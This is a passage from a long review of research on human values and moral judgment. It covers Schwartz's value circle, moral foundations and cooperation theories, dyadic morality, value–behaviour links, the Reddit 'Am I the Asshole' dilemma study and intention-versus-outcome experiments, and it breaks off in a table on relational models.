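Most tests of the circle use *multidimensional scaling*. A computer represents each question as a point on a plane, then moves the points to minimise stress, which measures how badly the distances between points match the correlations between answers. If people who identify with a rule-follower also tend to identify with someone who avoids danger, the points for those two questions end up close together. Researchers then check whether they can divide the plane into one region per value, in the predicted order.

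Schwartz and colleagues mapped 19 values using answers from 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. At least 17 of the values had their own region in 80% of the samples, and the four higher-order groups appeared in all of them. But benevolence and universalism were in the reverse of the predicted order in every sample, with partial exceptions in three. The team had dropped nine of the 57 questions after looking at the same data, which made the predictions easier to confirm than they would have been with new respondents. Nearly two thirds of the participants were students.

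Schwartz and Cieciuch later gave a revised questionnaire, in 32 language versions, to 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found all 19 values in the predicted order. The questionnaire measured 15 of the values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* that the questionnaire also measured the 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China.

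A stricter test gave weaker support for Schwartz's circle. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) point out in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* that multidimensional scaling is biased towards producing circles, and that researchers have to interpret the plots by eye. They collected 318 tables of correlations between the ten values, from 251,239 people in 65 countries, sorted them into eight groups with similar patterns, and fitted a mathematical model of a circle to each group. Only three groups both fitted well and roughly matched Schwartz's order. The analysis can't show much about sub-Saharan Africa, southern Asia or the region the team calls Confucian Asia, because only 26 of the tables came from those three regions.

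Neighbouring values can also be hard to separate. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes several studies of the European Social Survey in which researchers could distinguish only seven values and had to merge some neighbours. Schwartz can reply that if values are like colours, neighbours should blend into each other. But then blended neighbours can't count against his theory, so values that are far apart provide better evidence.

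Even there, the circle shows only that people who rate power highly don't tend to rate universalism highly as well. It doesn't directly show that Dana feels torn between the two when she makes a decision. The correlations between opposite values don't have to be negative, only lower than those between neighbours. Centring can also exaggerate conflict. A person's ten centred scores always add up to zero, so if the scores for each value vary equally across people, the correlations between values must average −1/9, even if people experience no conflict.

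Changes over time are better evidence. According to Steinert, when a value becomes more important to someone, neighbouring values tend to become more important too, and opposing values less important. After the September 11 attacks, for example, security briefly became more important to Finnish students, and openness to change less important. If the scores are centred, at least one other value has to fall when security rises, but centring doesn't determine which.

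Comparing countries' averages requires a further condition, *scalar invariance*, which means that people who care equally about a value give the same answers in every country. Researchers found that the seven values in the European Social Survey did not meet this condition. The values did meet the condition of *metric invariance*, which means that a given difference in how much people care makes the same difference to their answers everywhere. With metric invariance alone, a researcher can compare how strongly security is related to some attitude in Poland and Portugal, but cannot tell whether Poles care more about security. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reviewed 233 publications and found partial scalar invariance for the 21-question version, but they still caution against comparing countries' averages.

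### Do values predict what people do?

Bardi and Schwartz (2003) chose everyday behaviours that express each of the ten values, and compared people's values with how often they did these things. *Values and Behavior* reports strong relationships for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

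Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each of 209 things in the past year, from washing dishes to betting on sport (*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, 2019). They did not choose these behaviours to match the 19 values. Most correlations between the behaviours and the values, adjusted for age and gender, were weak. Among the strongest were 0.37 between tradition and listening to religious programmes, and 0.32 between self-direction of thought and buying books. Giving money to charity had a correlation of −0.01 with both kinds of benevolence and 0.05 with concern for all people.

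Combining the ten acts most closely related to each value gave correlations of 0.25 to 0.45, with an average of 0.32, so a value typically explained about 10% of the variation in the combined behaviour. The average would probably fall in a new sample, because the team selected the ten acts using the same people's answers. Even if a value were unrelated to all 209 acts, and the acts were unrelated to each other, the best ten would have a combined correlation of about 0.28 in a sample of this size. But many of the acts were related to each other, which lowers the 0.28, and a correlation of 0.37 is much too large to be chance.

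The data support the idea of opposed values better than they support precise prediction. People who got drunk more often tended to rate hedonism higher (0.26) and following rules lower (−0.19). People who listened to religious programmes more often tended to rate hedonism lower (−0.25). These correlations use centred scores, and centring usually makes negative correlations stronger.

Researchers have several explanations for the weak links. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms are partly responsible. If nearly everyone feels obliged to help a friend move house, people who care little about benevolence will help too. Habit may also matter, since people who wash the dishes every evening probably do so without thinking about their values.

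The situation may also fail to bring a value to mind. *Motivated decision-making* reports experiments in which reminding people of environmental values led them to choose greener products, but only if those values were central to how they saw themselves. Skimina and colleagues distinguish how much someone cares about a value in general from how much it matters to her at a particular moment. In a second study, they contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week, asking what they had just been doing and how important each of nine values was to them while they did it. Asking so soon afterwards reduces memory errors, but people may report whichever value makes sense of what they have just done.

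Different people may also do the same thing for opposite reasons. If some people give to charity out of concern for others and some to gain status, the correlations between giving and each value can cancel out. A model that predicts behaviour from one value at a time would miss both motives.

Another explanation is that the questions are too general. Schneider, Striebing and colleagues (2024) argue in *Establishing circularity* that questions about values at work should predict outcomes at work better than questions about life in general. Among 853 employees in Germany, a questionnaire about values at work improved predictions of how well people felt their values matched their employer's. However, this feeling is an attitude rather than behaviour, and the questionnaire and the measure of felt match both asked about work values.

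A value may also be more closely related to behaviour among people who rate it highly. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues found this pattern. In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues found it for behaviour one and two years later, in samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australians. Dana's high score for benevolence may therefore be more informative about her behaviour than her middling score for security.

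### Gouveia's six values

Valdiney Gouveia's *functional theory* classifies values by two functions. Values express either survival needs or "thriving" needs, such as intellectual and emotional stimulation. They also guide people towards personal goals, social goals, or central goals that can serve both. Combining the two types of need with the three types of goal gives six basic values, each measured with three more specific ones.

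| | Personal goals | Central goals | Social goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving needs | Excitement: emotion, pleasure, sexuality | Suprapersonal: beauty, knowledge, maturity | Interactive: affection, belonging, support |
| Survival needs | Promotion: power, prestige, success | Existence: health, stability, survival | Normative: obedience, religiosity, tradition |

Schwartz objected that Gouveia's theory isn't distinct from his own. Much of it does overlap, since promotion is close to achievement and power, and normative values are close to tradition and conformity. But Gouveia's theory has a clear place for health, unlike Schwartz's. Schwartz's theory had put health under security, but in 45% of 255 samples that he and his colleagues examined, the question about health was in a region distant from security. They concluded that health may be a separate value whose meaning differs between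 cultures.

Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018) compared the two theories in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, using self-reports from 236 students at Cardiff University. The students also divided points between themselves and a stranger, in a task much like the games economists use to measure social preferences. The table shows how much of the variation in each outcome the measures explained, adjusted for the number of scores.

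| | Schwartz's 19 values | Gouveia's 6 values | Dividing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others | 14% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Mental health | 16% | 3% | Under 1% |
| Environmental behaviour | 23% | 8% | 2% |

Schwartz's values did best on all three, and Gouveia's added little once Schwartz's were included. But Schwartz's questionnaire had 57 questions and Gouveia's had 18, and the adjustment doesn't correct for the greater reliability that a longer questionnaire can have. Much of the advantage on environmental behaviour may also come from questions about caring for nature, which are almost about the behaviour itself. Caring for nature had a correlation of 0.48 with environmental behaviour, while concern for all people had one of 0.22. Hanel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Gouveia's values had slightly stronger correlations with behaviour, so the comparison isn't settled. Nine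 in ten of their own participants were women, and all were psychology students.

### From ranked goals to a judgment

Even a model with perfectly accurate scores for Dana's values would still need information about how cancelling on her friend affects each goal to predict whether she will do it. The psychologist Kurt Lewin argued that values guide people by influencing how they see a situation and which concrete aims they adopt in it. Someone who values loyalty has to see a situation as involving loyalty before that value can affect what she does. Dana might see cancelling as letting a friend down, or as earning rent money. If she needs the money to look after a sick relative, benevolence gives her a reason to cancel as well as a reason not to.

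The theory also has no rule for combining the goals. Suppose that taking the shift serves achievement and security, goes against benevolence, and affects all three equally. Dana's original scores give 5.0 + 4.5 − 5.5 = 4.0, which favours taking the shift, but her centred scores give 0.6 + 0.1 − 1.1 = −0.4, which favours helping her friend. Schwartz designed the scores to show how important each goal is to a person relative to their other goals, so they provide no basis for adding the scores or for choosing between these sums.

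## Do moral judgments rest on one concern or several?

Schwartz's basic values describe what people want in general, including pleasure and power. Moral psychologists ask the narrower question of why people call some acts right and others wrong. According to *moral foundations theory*, people have several separate moral concerns, which evolved for different purposes. *Morality-as-cooperation* traces moral rules to seven ways of solving problems that arise when people live together. *Dyadic morality* explains all moral judgments by the single perception that somebody is harming somebody else. A model based on dyadic morality would need to represent only how harmful an act seems to the person judging it. A model based on either of the other two theories would also need to represent things like disloyalty and disrespect, with a separate score for how much each person minds each one.

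### Five foundations, then six

Early moral psychologists mostly studied ideas about justice and physical harm, and treated rules about food or ritual as mere convention. The anthropologist Richard Shweder challenged this in the 1980s after interviewing people in Chicago and members of the priestly Brahmin caste in India. Both groups condemned unjustified violence, but only the Brahmins thought it wrong for a son to eat chicken soon after his father's death. They spoke of polluting the soul and defiling the body.

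Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph built on this work in 2004 by proposing five foundations of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each supposedly evolved to deal with a recurring problem. Purity, for instance, began as an aversion to poisonous food and diseased corpses, and people later extended it to sex and religion. Everyone is born with all five, but culture and upbringing affect how strongly each develops. The theory therefore predicts that people differ along several dimensions, not just one, and that some condemn acts they don't think harm anyone.

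Haidt and others published the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) in 2011. Half of its 30 questions ask how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was cruel, is when the respondent decides whether an act is right or wrong. The other half ask whether the respondent agrees with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history". In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity.

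Critics objected that "fairness" can mean equal shares or rewards according to merit. In 2023 Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, split it in two and published a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most people who take part in psychology experiments.)

| Foundation | Concern | Example of a statement, shortened |
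|---|---|---|
| Care | Not hurting others physically or emotionally | Everyone should comfort people who are going through something hard |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | The world would be better if everyone earned the same |
| Proportionality | Rewards in proportion to merit or contribution | People who work harder should end up with more money |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group against others | Children should learn to be loyal to their country |
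| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and tradition | Obedience to parents is an important virtue |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | Chastity is an important virtue |

Among 3,902 people in 19 countries, the correlation between equality and proportionality scores averaged only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. The old fairness score therefore probably combined two different concerns. But all six equality statements are about how people share money, rewards or resources, so a high equality score doesn't show whether someone minds a parent favouring one child or a friend jumping a queue.

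### Seven kinds of cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry derives moral concerns from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. In some of these situations everyone can gain, but only if people behave in certain ways. When two people can trade favours, for example, each would do best by accepting favours and never returning them, but if both did this, the trade would stop. They can keep it going by helping only people who help in return, and Curry argues that this is why people admire gratitude and condemn cheating. Two rivals for the same territory can likewise avoid injury if both display their strength and the weaker one gives way. The theory can explain why people admire both bravery and deference, though these look like opposites.

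Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the prediction that people everywhere regard seven kinds of cooperation as good. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from around the world and found 3,460 paragraphs that might be about morality. Three raters, two of whom co-wrote the paper, looked for signs that people approved or disapproved of each kind of behaviour.

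| Problem | Solution | Kind of morality | Societies where the records show approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources among relatives | Help kin | Family values | 78% |
| Coordinating with others | Act together | Group loyalty | 73% |
| Free riders | Help those who help in return | Reciprocity | 72% |
| Contests | Display strength | Bravery | 53% |
| Contests | Give way to the stronger | Respect | 58% |
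| Dividing something disputed | Compromise | Fairness | 15% |
| Disputes over who owns something | Leave it to whoever has it already | Property rights | 90% |

The raters found 962 signs of approval or disapproval, and 961 were of approval. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. The low figure for fairness partly reflects a strict definition, since sharing counted only if it settled or prevented a dispute. The raters also agreed poorly about fairness at first, with a kappa of 0.14. A value may be missing only because no anthropologist wrote about it, since societies described in more paragraphs tended to show more of the seven values.

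The near-perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because raters could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a sign of approval. The theory also accepts that people may condemn cooperation that interferes with larger-scale cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank, so its defenders can explain away some counterexamples. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would refute the theory. He also argued that Curry and colleagues had tested only half of it, because they would also need to show that people *don't* moralise behaviour unrelated to cooperation. People in most places seem to care a great deal about sex and the treatment of the dead, and it is hard to see either as a matter of cooperation.

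Even if all societies approve of all seven, a model would still have to represent which matters most when they conflict. The records contained 18 such conflicts, half of them between helping one's family and helping one's group. The team had the impression that some societies put family first and others the group, but they didn't measure this.

### Can a wrong be harmless?

According to Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality, people condemn any act to the degree that they see an agent harming a vulnerable victim. "Dyadic" refers to these two parties. Only *perceived* harm matters, and perceptions can differ between cultures. The Brahmins believed that a son who ate chicken would stop his father's soul from reaching the afterlife, so they may have seen a victim where people in Chicago saw none. The theory predicts that people who condemn a supposedly harmless act see some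 harm in it.

The best-known evidence against this prediction comes from a story Haidt wrote to be harmless, in which a brother and sister have safe, consensual sex. If participants called it wrong because the couple might have deformed children, the interviewer reminded them that the couple used contraception. Participants eventually ran out of reasons. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and concluded that an intuition, not reasoning about harm, had produced their judgment.

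In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) reply that people can also perceive harm intuitively, and that participants may never have accepted the story as harmless. This seems right. Someone who condemns drunk driving needn't change her mind when she hears that the driver got home safely. But the reply shows only that the story doesn't refute the dyadic theory, not that the theory is true.

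Comparing "harm" stories with "purity" stories is also difficult because they usually differ in more than one way. *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others* contrasts two typical examples, sticking a pin into a child's palm and eating human flesh. Besides differing in harm and impurity, these acts differ in whom they affect, since the pin hurts someone else while eating human flesh mainly affects the eater. *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts* describes a study that accounted for this difference using people's ratings of how harmful, impure and wrong various acts were. Perceived harm predicted wrongness about equally well whether the act affected someone else or only the person doing it, as the dyadic theory implies. But perceived impurity also predicted wrongness, even after accounting for harm, and did so more strongly for acts that people do to themselves.

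This counts against the view that harm is the only concern, though not decisively. The ratings can't show which judgment came first. People may call an act harmful because they already think it wrong, and "impure" may be little more than another word for wrong when an act involves nobody else.

Another worry is that the idea of harm can stretch to cover anything. If damage to a soul or to the fabric of society counts, a theorist can find a victim in whatever people condemn. As with Krupka and Weber's norms, researchers therefore have to measure perceived harm separately rather than infer it from people's condemnation of an act.

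### Is purity a single concern?

Purity matters most in this dispute because it is the foundation that looks least like harm. Gray and colleagues reviewed how psychologists had defined and measured purity in papers published from 1990 to 2019. They found about nine meanings, from respecting God to not eating disgusting things. The papers' examples of impurity included selling one's soul, keeping an untidy home and deliberately wearing unmatched clothes. Gray and colleagues argue that such acts have little in common except that they do not obviously harm another person. They grant that people often use the language of purity to condemn things, but find no good evidence that a separate mental mechanism produces these judgments.

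Results from the MFQ-2 partly support this criticism. Atari and colleagues calculated how strongly each question was related to the concern it was meant to measure, with 1 as the strongest possible link. For purity, the figures were 0.84 for valuing chastity and 0.79 for admiring people who stay virgins until marriage, but only 0.25 for preferring natural medicines and 0.21 for treating the body as a temple. The purity score therefore measures attitudes to sex more than a general concern with contamination.

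But even if purity is a mixture, moral judgments need not all rest on harm, and there might be more concerns than Haidt and Joseph thought. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) used data from 11,496 people to look for a better model of the original questionnaire. They left care and fairness unchanged but separated purity from sanctity, and loyalty to one's clan from loyalty to one's country, which gave seven foundations. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) report in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* that recent work with the new questionnaire also suggests separating loyalty to one's group from loyalty to one's country.

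### Testing the questionnaires

If loyalty and authority are separate concerns, a person's answer to one question about loyalty should predict her other answers about loyalty better than it predicts her answers about authority. *Factor analysis* tests this by looking for groups of questions, called factors, that people tend to answer alike. Researchers can also specify the factors in advance and calculate how well they account for the answers. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

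Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, tested the MFQ and their own Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire (MAC-Q). De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, tested a short version of the MFQ on students in Belgium. They also tested the Sacredness Scale, on which people state how much money they would need to do things such as kick a dog in the head. The table also includes the MFQ-2 results. Reliabilities are Cronbach's alphas, except those for the MFQ-2, which are omegas, a related measure that is usually somewhat higher.

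| Questionnaire | Sample | Reliability | Factors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ, relevance questions | 1,042 UK adults | 0.60–0.75 | Three, not the predicted five |
| MFQ, agreement questions | Same | 0.28–0.68 | Five, but not the predicted ones |
| MFQ, short version | 1,496 Belgian students | 0.41–0.53 | Computer could not fit the five-factor model |
| Sacredness Scale | Same | 0.53–0.71 | Predicted five (CFI 0.94) |
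| MAC-Q, relevance questions | 1,392 UK adults | 0.76–0.86 | Predicted seven |
| MAC-Q, agreement questions | Same | 0.53–0.83 | Predicted seven |
| MAC-Q, relevance questions | 469 US adults | 0.76–0.88 | Predicted seven |
| MAC-Q, agreement questions | Same | 0.64–0.86 | Five, not the predicted seven |
| MFQ-2 | 3,902 people in 19 countries | 0.73–0.95 | Predicted six |

The original MFQ measured moral concerns poorly. In the British sample, questions about care and fairness formed one factor, and relevance questions about loyalty and authority formed another. Fairness had an alpha of 0.41 in Belgium, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.15 between pairs of questions, so the total is a poor measure of any one person's concern for fairness.

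The five-factor model of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has often fit poorly in the West as well as elsewhere, though psychologists often describe this as a problem outside the West. The evidence for the model outside the West is certainly weak. Iurino and Saucier, in *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries*, could not reproduce the five factors with the short version. According to Atari and colleagues, the questionnaire also failed in Iran and in a study of young Muslims in Pakistan. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports that the five factors held across 30 societies, but the links between questions and factors differed between Western and other countries. Curry and colleagues list comparative fit indices (CFIs) from earlier studies of 0.88 in Italy, 0.83 in New Zealand, 0.78 in Turkey, and 0.68 in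 both South Korea and Sweden.

The MAC-Q's better results don't prove that the theory behind it is better. Curry and colleagues cut 154 questions to 42, partly by keeping those that correlated best with other questions about the same kind of cooperation. Their British results come from the same people whose answers they used to choose the questions, an advantage the MFQ didn't have. The American results are a fairer test, and there the agreement questions produced only five factors. Curry and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why people rated purity as relevant to morality.

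The MFQ-2 has a similar weakness, because its designers chose the final 36 questions using answers from the 19 countries. When each question could count towards only one foundation, the CFI was 0.896, just below the usual standard. Comparing countries' averages also requires scalar invariance, and the MFQ-2 came close enough to it for every foundation except purity. So a researcher can compare average care scores in Japan and Kenya, but should be cautious about comparing purity scores.

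The Sacredness Scale's five factors fitted well, but a single factor fitted almost as well, with a CFI of 0.90. When De Buck and Pauwels combined care with fairness and loyalty with authority, the correlations between the three resulting scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. So people who refused to hurt an animal for money also tended to refuse to betray a group or do something degrading. This might mean that moral judgments rest largely on one concern. But some people may dislike taking money for any bad act, or take imaginary offers less seriously, and either would raise all the correlations.

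Factor analysis cannot settle the argument with the dyadic theory, because factors describe differences between people. Suppose everyone condemns acts only because they see harm in them, but some people see great harm in disobedience and others in broken promises. Questions about obedience would then form one factor and questions about promises another, even though every judgment rested on the same concern.

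### The foundations theorists' reply

Atari and colleagues accept much of the criticism of the original questionnaire. They dropped the relevance questions, which had lowered its reliability, and wrote new ones in several rounds with data from India, Iran, Ecuador, China and the United States. They also deny that the theory depends on having exactly five foundations. Its founders wrote in 2013 that they did not know how many there were and invited others to add or remove some. To qualify as a foundation, a concern should be common in people's judgments of others, produce automatic feelings, appear widely across cultures, show signs of being innate and fit an existing evolutionary explanation.

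They also argue that separate scores are useful. People with high purity scores tend to be more easily disgusted and attend religious services more often, while people with high care scores tend to be more empathetic. In a 2012 study, scores on the original questionnaire helped predict Americans' positions on divisive political issues even after accounting for ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics.

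This is a good reason to keep more than one score, but it doesn't refute the dyadic theory, because Gray and colleagues can reply that people with different scores see harm in different places. To decide between the two theories, researchers would need to separate perceived harm from other moral concerns, for example by changing people's beliefs about whether an act harms anyone and checking whether they still condemn it. Extra foundations also make moral foundations theory harder to refute, like extra terms in a utility function.

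### Do moral values predict everyday behaviour?

van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, tested whether scores like these predict what people do. They ran three studies in the Netherlands, all based on people's reports of their own behaviour and adjusted for age, gender and education. The effects below are standardised, so 0.10 means that a person one standard deviation higher on the value is expected to be a tenth of a standard deviation higher on the behaviour.

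The first study, of 2,320 people, used six MFQ questions about care and fairness. Scores on these questions had no statistically significant relationship with volunteering for humanitarian, environmental or religious organisations. Their effect on hours spent caring informally for others was 0.03, which was also not significant.

In the second study, 1,396 people, mostly young and highly educated, reported how closely they had followed the government's rules during the first COVID-19 lockdown. They also answered 12 questions from the MAC-Q that measured loyalty, reciprocity, deference and fairness. The largest effect was that of fairness on keeping a distance from others (0.15). Deference, which includes obeying authority, had no significant effect on following any of the rules. Adding all four values explained at most another 2.7% of the variation in behaviour.

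In the third study, of 2,379 people, van den Berg and colleagues compared the six general questions with six about animals, such as whether society has a duty to promote animal welfare. Neither set predicted much about how often people ate chicken. The general score had an effect of 0.07 on eating meat substitutes, which almost disappeared once the animal questions were included. The animal score had an effect of 0.23 and raised the share of variation explained from 5.2% to 9.9%. So asking Ruth about animals would probably help more in predicting whether she will choose the lentils than asking her about cruelty and fairness in general.

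Van den Berg and colleagues explain the weak results by the number of steps between a value and an act. Dana may value keeping her word, but she first has to notice that cancelling would let her friend down, then judge that this matters more than whatever she would do with the money, decide to act on that judgment, and turn up on Saturday. Circumstances can interfere at every step. The same value can also lead to opposite acts. Out of care, one person might speed to get his mother to hospital, while another keeps to the limit to avoid endangering anyone. Priorities can also change with the situation. A civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty may refuse to bend the rules to get a friend a permit, but would still save that friend from drowning before a stranger.

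The explanation is plausible, but the studies test it only indirectly because none of them measured the four steps. Several of the animal questions are also about attitudes close to the behaviour, such as feeling a strong bond with animals, so they would probably predict that behaviour better even if the explanation were wrong.

Some of the weakness may also come from unreliable measures. The four values in the lockdown study had alphas of only 0.49 to 0.61. Correcting for this would raise the largest effect from 0.15 to about 0.24, which is still about 6% of the variation. Van den Berg and colleagues tried entering the 12 questions separately, but this doesn't solve the problem, because single answers are even less reliable than totals. But unreliable value scores can't explain the results for voluntary work and informal care, because the six MFQ questions had an alpha of 0.88. A better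 objection is that those studies left out loyalty, authority and purity, which might matter more to someone who volunteers for a church. Earlier studies of moral values and particular kinds of behaviour found somewhat stronger correlations, but these rarely exceeded 0.2 to 0.3, or 4% to 9% of the variation.

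## How do people judge a particular act between particular people?

A person's score for care or loyalty describes her in general, but everyday judgments are usually about one act by one person towards another. Someone who hears that Dana cancelled on a friend will probably want to know whether she meant to leave the friend stranded, whether the friend managed without her, and how close the two are. Psychologists have tested how such facts change people's judgments, mostly with short invented stories. A recent study started instead with situations people had worried about in their own lives.

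### What people worry about

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Most replies give a verdict of "you're the asshole" or "not the asshole", and researchers have used these verdicts to test language models. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 posts and over 11 million comments from 2018 to 2021.

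To draw its categories from the posts rather than from an existing theory, the team read about 400 posts, listed the kinds of dilemma they found, and revised the list until they had 29. Then 1,227 people labelled 5,090 posts, and a language model trained on their labels classified the rest. A post could have several labels. The team measured condemnation as the share of verdicts against the writer, giving more weight to comments that other users had endorsed. The average share was 31%.

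| Type of dilemma | What the writer may have done | Share of posts | Condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational transgression | Something the other person disapproves of | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Overreaction | Reacted too strongly to someone | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Relational omission | Not done what the other person wants or expects | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 22.9% | 34.7% |
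| Private emotion | Felt something inappropriate that nobody else knows about | 12.7% | 28.1% |
| Judgmentalness | Passed judgment on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |

Relational transgression is a broad category that could include most quarrels about something a person did, so its high share is partly due to how it is defined. But over 80% of the posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, such as with a mother or a boyfriend, while moral psychologists have mostly studied acts between strangers.

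Users condemned dishonesty most. The condemnation rate was 45.3% for cheating someone in a cooperative or trusting situation, 43.2% for deliberate dishonesty, and 39.2% for intentional harm. Yudkin and colleagues suggest that people are especially alert to breaches of trust. The differences are small, though (0.15 and 0.10 standard deviations). The harms on the forum are also probably mild, because people who have done something plainly cruel have little reason to ask whether it was wrong. A supporter of dyadic morality could also reply that users condemned the lies because they thought the lies harmed someone.

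Dana's story would count as a broken promise, deliberate dishonesty and a relational omission. Of the 29 types, users condemned relational omissions least and deliberate dishonesty nearly the most, and the catalogue has no rule for combining the two. The catalogue lists what people worry about, but can't by itself predict how they would judge a new case.

Yudkin and colleagues also counted words associated with the moral foundations in each post. Several types of dilemma, including deliberate dishonesty and relational omission, had correlations below 0.1 with every foundation. They conclude that everyday dilemmas don't reduce to the foundations. The evidence is weak because counting words is a crude way to detect a moral concern. Even unfair division, which ought to match the fairness foundation closely, had a correlation of only 0.29 with it.

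The forum isn't a random sample of people or of dilemmas, and about 44% of Reddit users are aged 18 to 29. Readers hear only the writer's side, and "asshole" describes a person's character more than an act. The language model's labels are also imperfect; their average correlation with people's was 0.51, compared with 0.58 for a single human rater.

To check their results, Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 Americans, chosen to match the census, to describe a time when they had worried about being in the wrong. The types that were common on Reddit tended to be common in this sample too (a correlation of 0.73), and the types that Reddit users condemned tended to get higher ratings of wrongness from a separate group (0.68). But the most common type changed to unintended harm. So the catalogue seems to suit Americans in general, though the exact percentages apply only to Reddit. Neither sample shows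 what people worry about in other countries.

### Intention, cause and outcome

Reddit users condemned intentional harm only 4.5 percentage points more than unintended harm. The two sets of posts also differ in many other ways, so this small gap doesn't show that intentions hardly matter. An experimenter can isolate the effect of intention by changing only that part of the story.

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) used eight stories and varied three facts in each: whether a person wants to cause harm, whether they think they will, and whether the harm happens. In one story, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. Jenny either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and either thinks the heat will burn it or doesn't. Then either the metal burns her partner, or her partner happens to let go in time. Combining these facts gives eight versions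 of each story. Volunteers on a website each read eight stories and answered the same question about each one on a scale from 1 to 7, with 160 people for each question. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each fact explained.

| Question | Jenny's belief | Jenny's desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
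| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

These shares are based on squared differences between ratings, which makes the outcome look less important than it was. Whether Jenny's partner got burned changed the blame ratings about two thirds as much as Jenny's belief did (√(22/50) ≈ 0.66), and the wrongness ratings about a fifth as much. A dataset that mixes questions about wrongness with questions about blame will therefore contain two patterns of judgment.

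In another experiment, someone always got hurt, but sometimes Jenny's partner let go of the metal and then picked up a different hot piece. Whether Jenny caused the burn explained 56% of the variation in blame, while her belief explained only 25%. Oddly, when Jenny tried and failed to burn her partner, people blamed her less if the other piece burned her partner than if nobody got burned.

Cushman explains this by two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider what the person intended. When the partner picks up the other piece of metal, people looking for the cause of the harm clear Jenny. When nobody gets hurt, the first process doesn't start, so people judge her by her intentions alone.

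*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of later research, discusses negligence as another explanation of why outcomes matter. If the metal burns her partner, people may infer that Jenny should have been more careful. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found in 2019 that people did infer more carelessness from worse outcomes, but that worse outcomes still increased punishment after accounting for this. Negligence also doesn't easily explain Cushman's odd result, because Jenny meant to burn her partner whether or not the other piece of metal caused a burn.

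The contrast between wrongness and blame may be less sharp than Cushman's figures suggest. In *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, 27 people rated how permissible various acts were, with higher ratings meaning more permissible. Causing harm lowered the average rating from 5.86 to 3.48 when there was no bad intention, and from 2.32 to 1.29 when there was one. So the outcome made a large difference to judgments of permissibility, especially for accidents.

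Moral judgments can also affect what people think someone intended. In studies by Joshua Knobe, people called a side effect intentional if it harmed the environment but not if it helped. In a 1992 study by Mark Alicke, people judged a driver who caused an accident while speeding home. They attributed a worse state of mind to him if he was going to hide cocaine than if he was going to hide an anniversary present. A model that infers intention first and then calculates blame would not capture this effect.

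These findings come mainly from stories about harm, and people judge good acts differently. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people blame someone much less for harm she couldn't control, but they don't similarly reduce praise for help she couldn't control.

### How the relationship changes the judgment

If Dana had cancelled on a removal firm that was paying her, people would probably object for different reasons. In *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation*, Rai and Fiske (2011) argue that people judge acts by what a relationship requires. They start from a theory Fiske developed among the Moose people of Burkina Faso, which holds that people everywhere build their relationships from four models (*Relational Models Theory*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Rai and Fiske link each model to a moral motive. The last column of the table applies them to helping someone move house.

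| Model | Moral motive | Reason to help |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Unity: care for and protect one's group | She needs help |
| Authority ranking | Hierarchy: respect superiors, who must lead and protect in return | She is the head of the family and asked for it |
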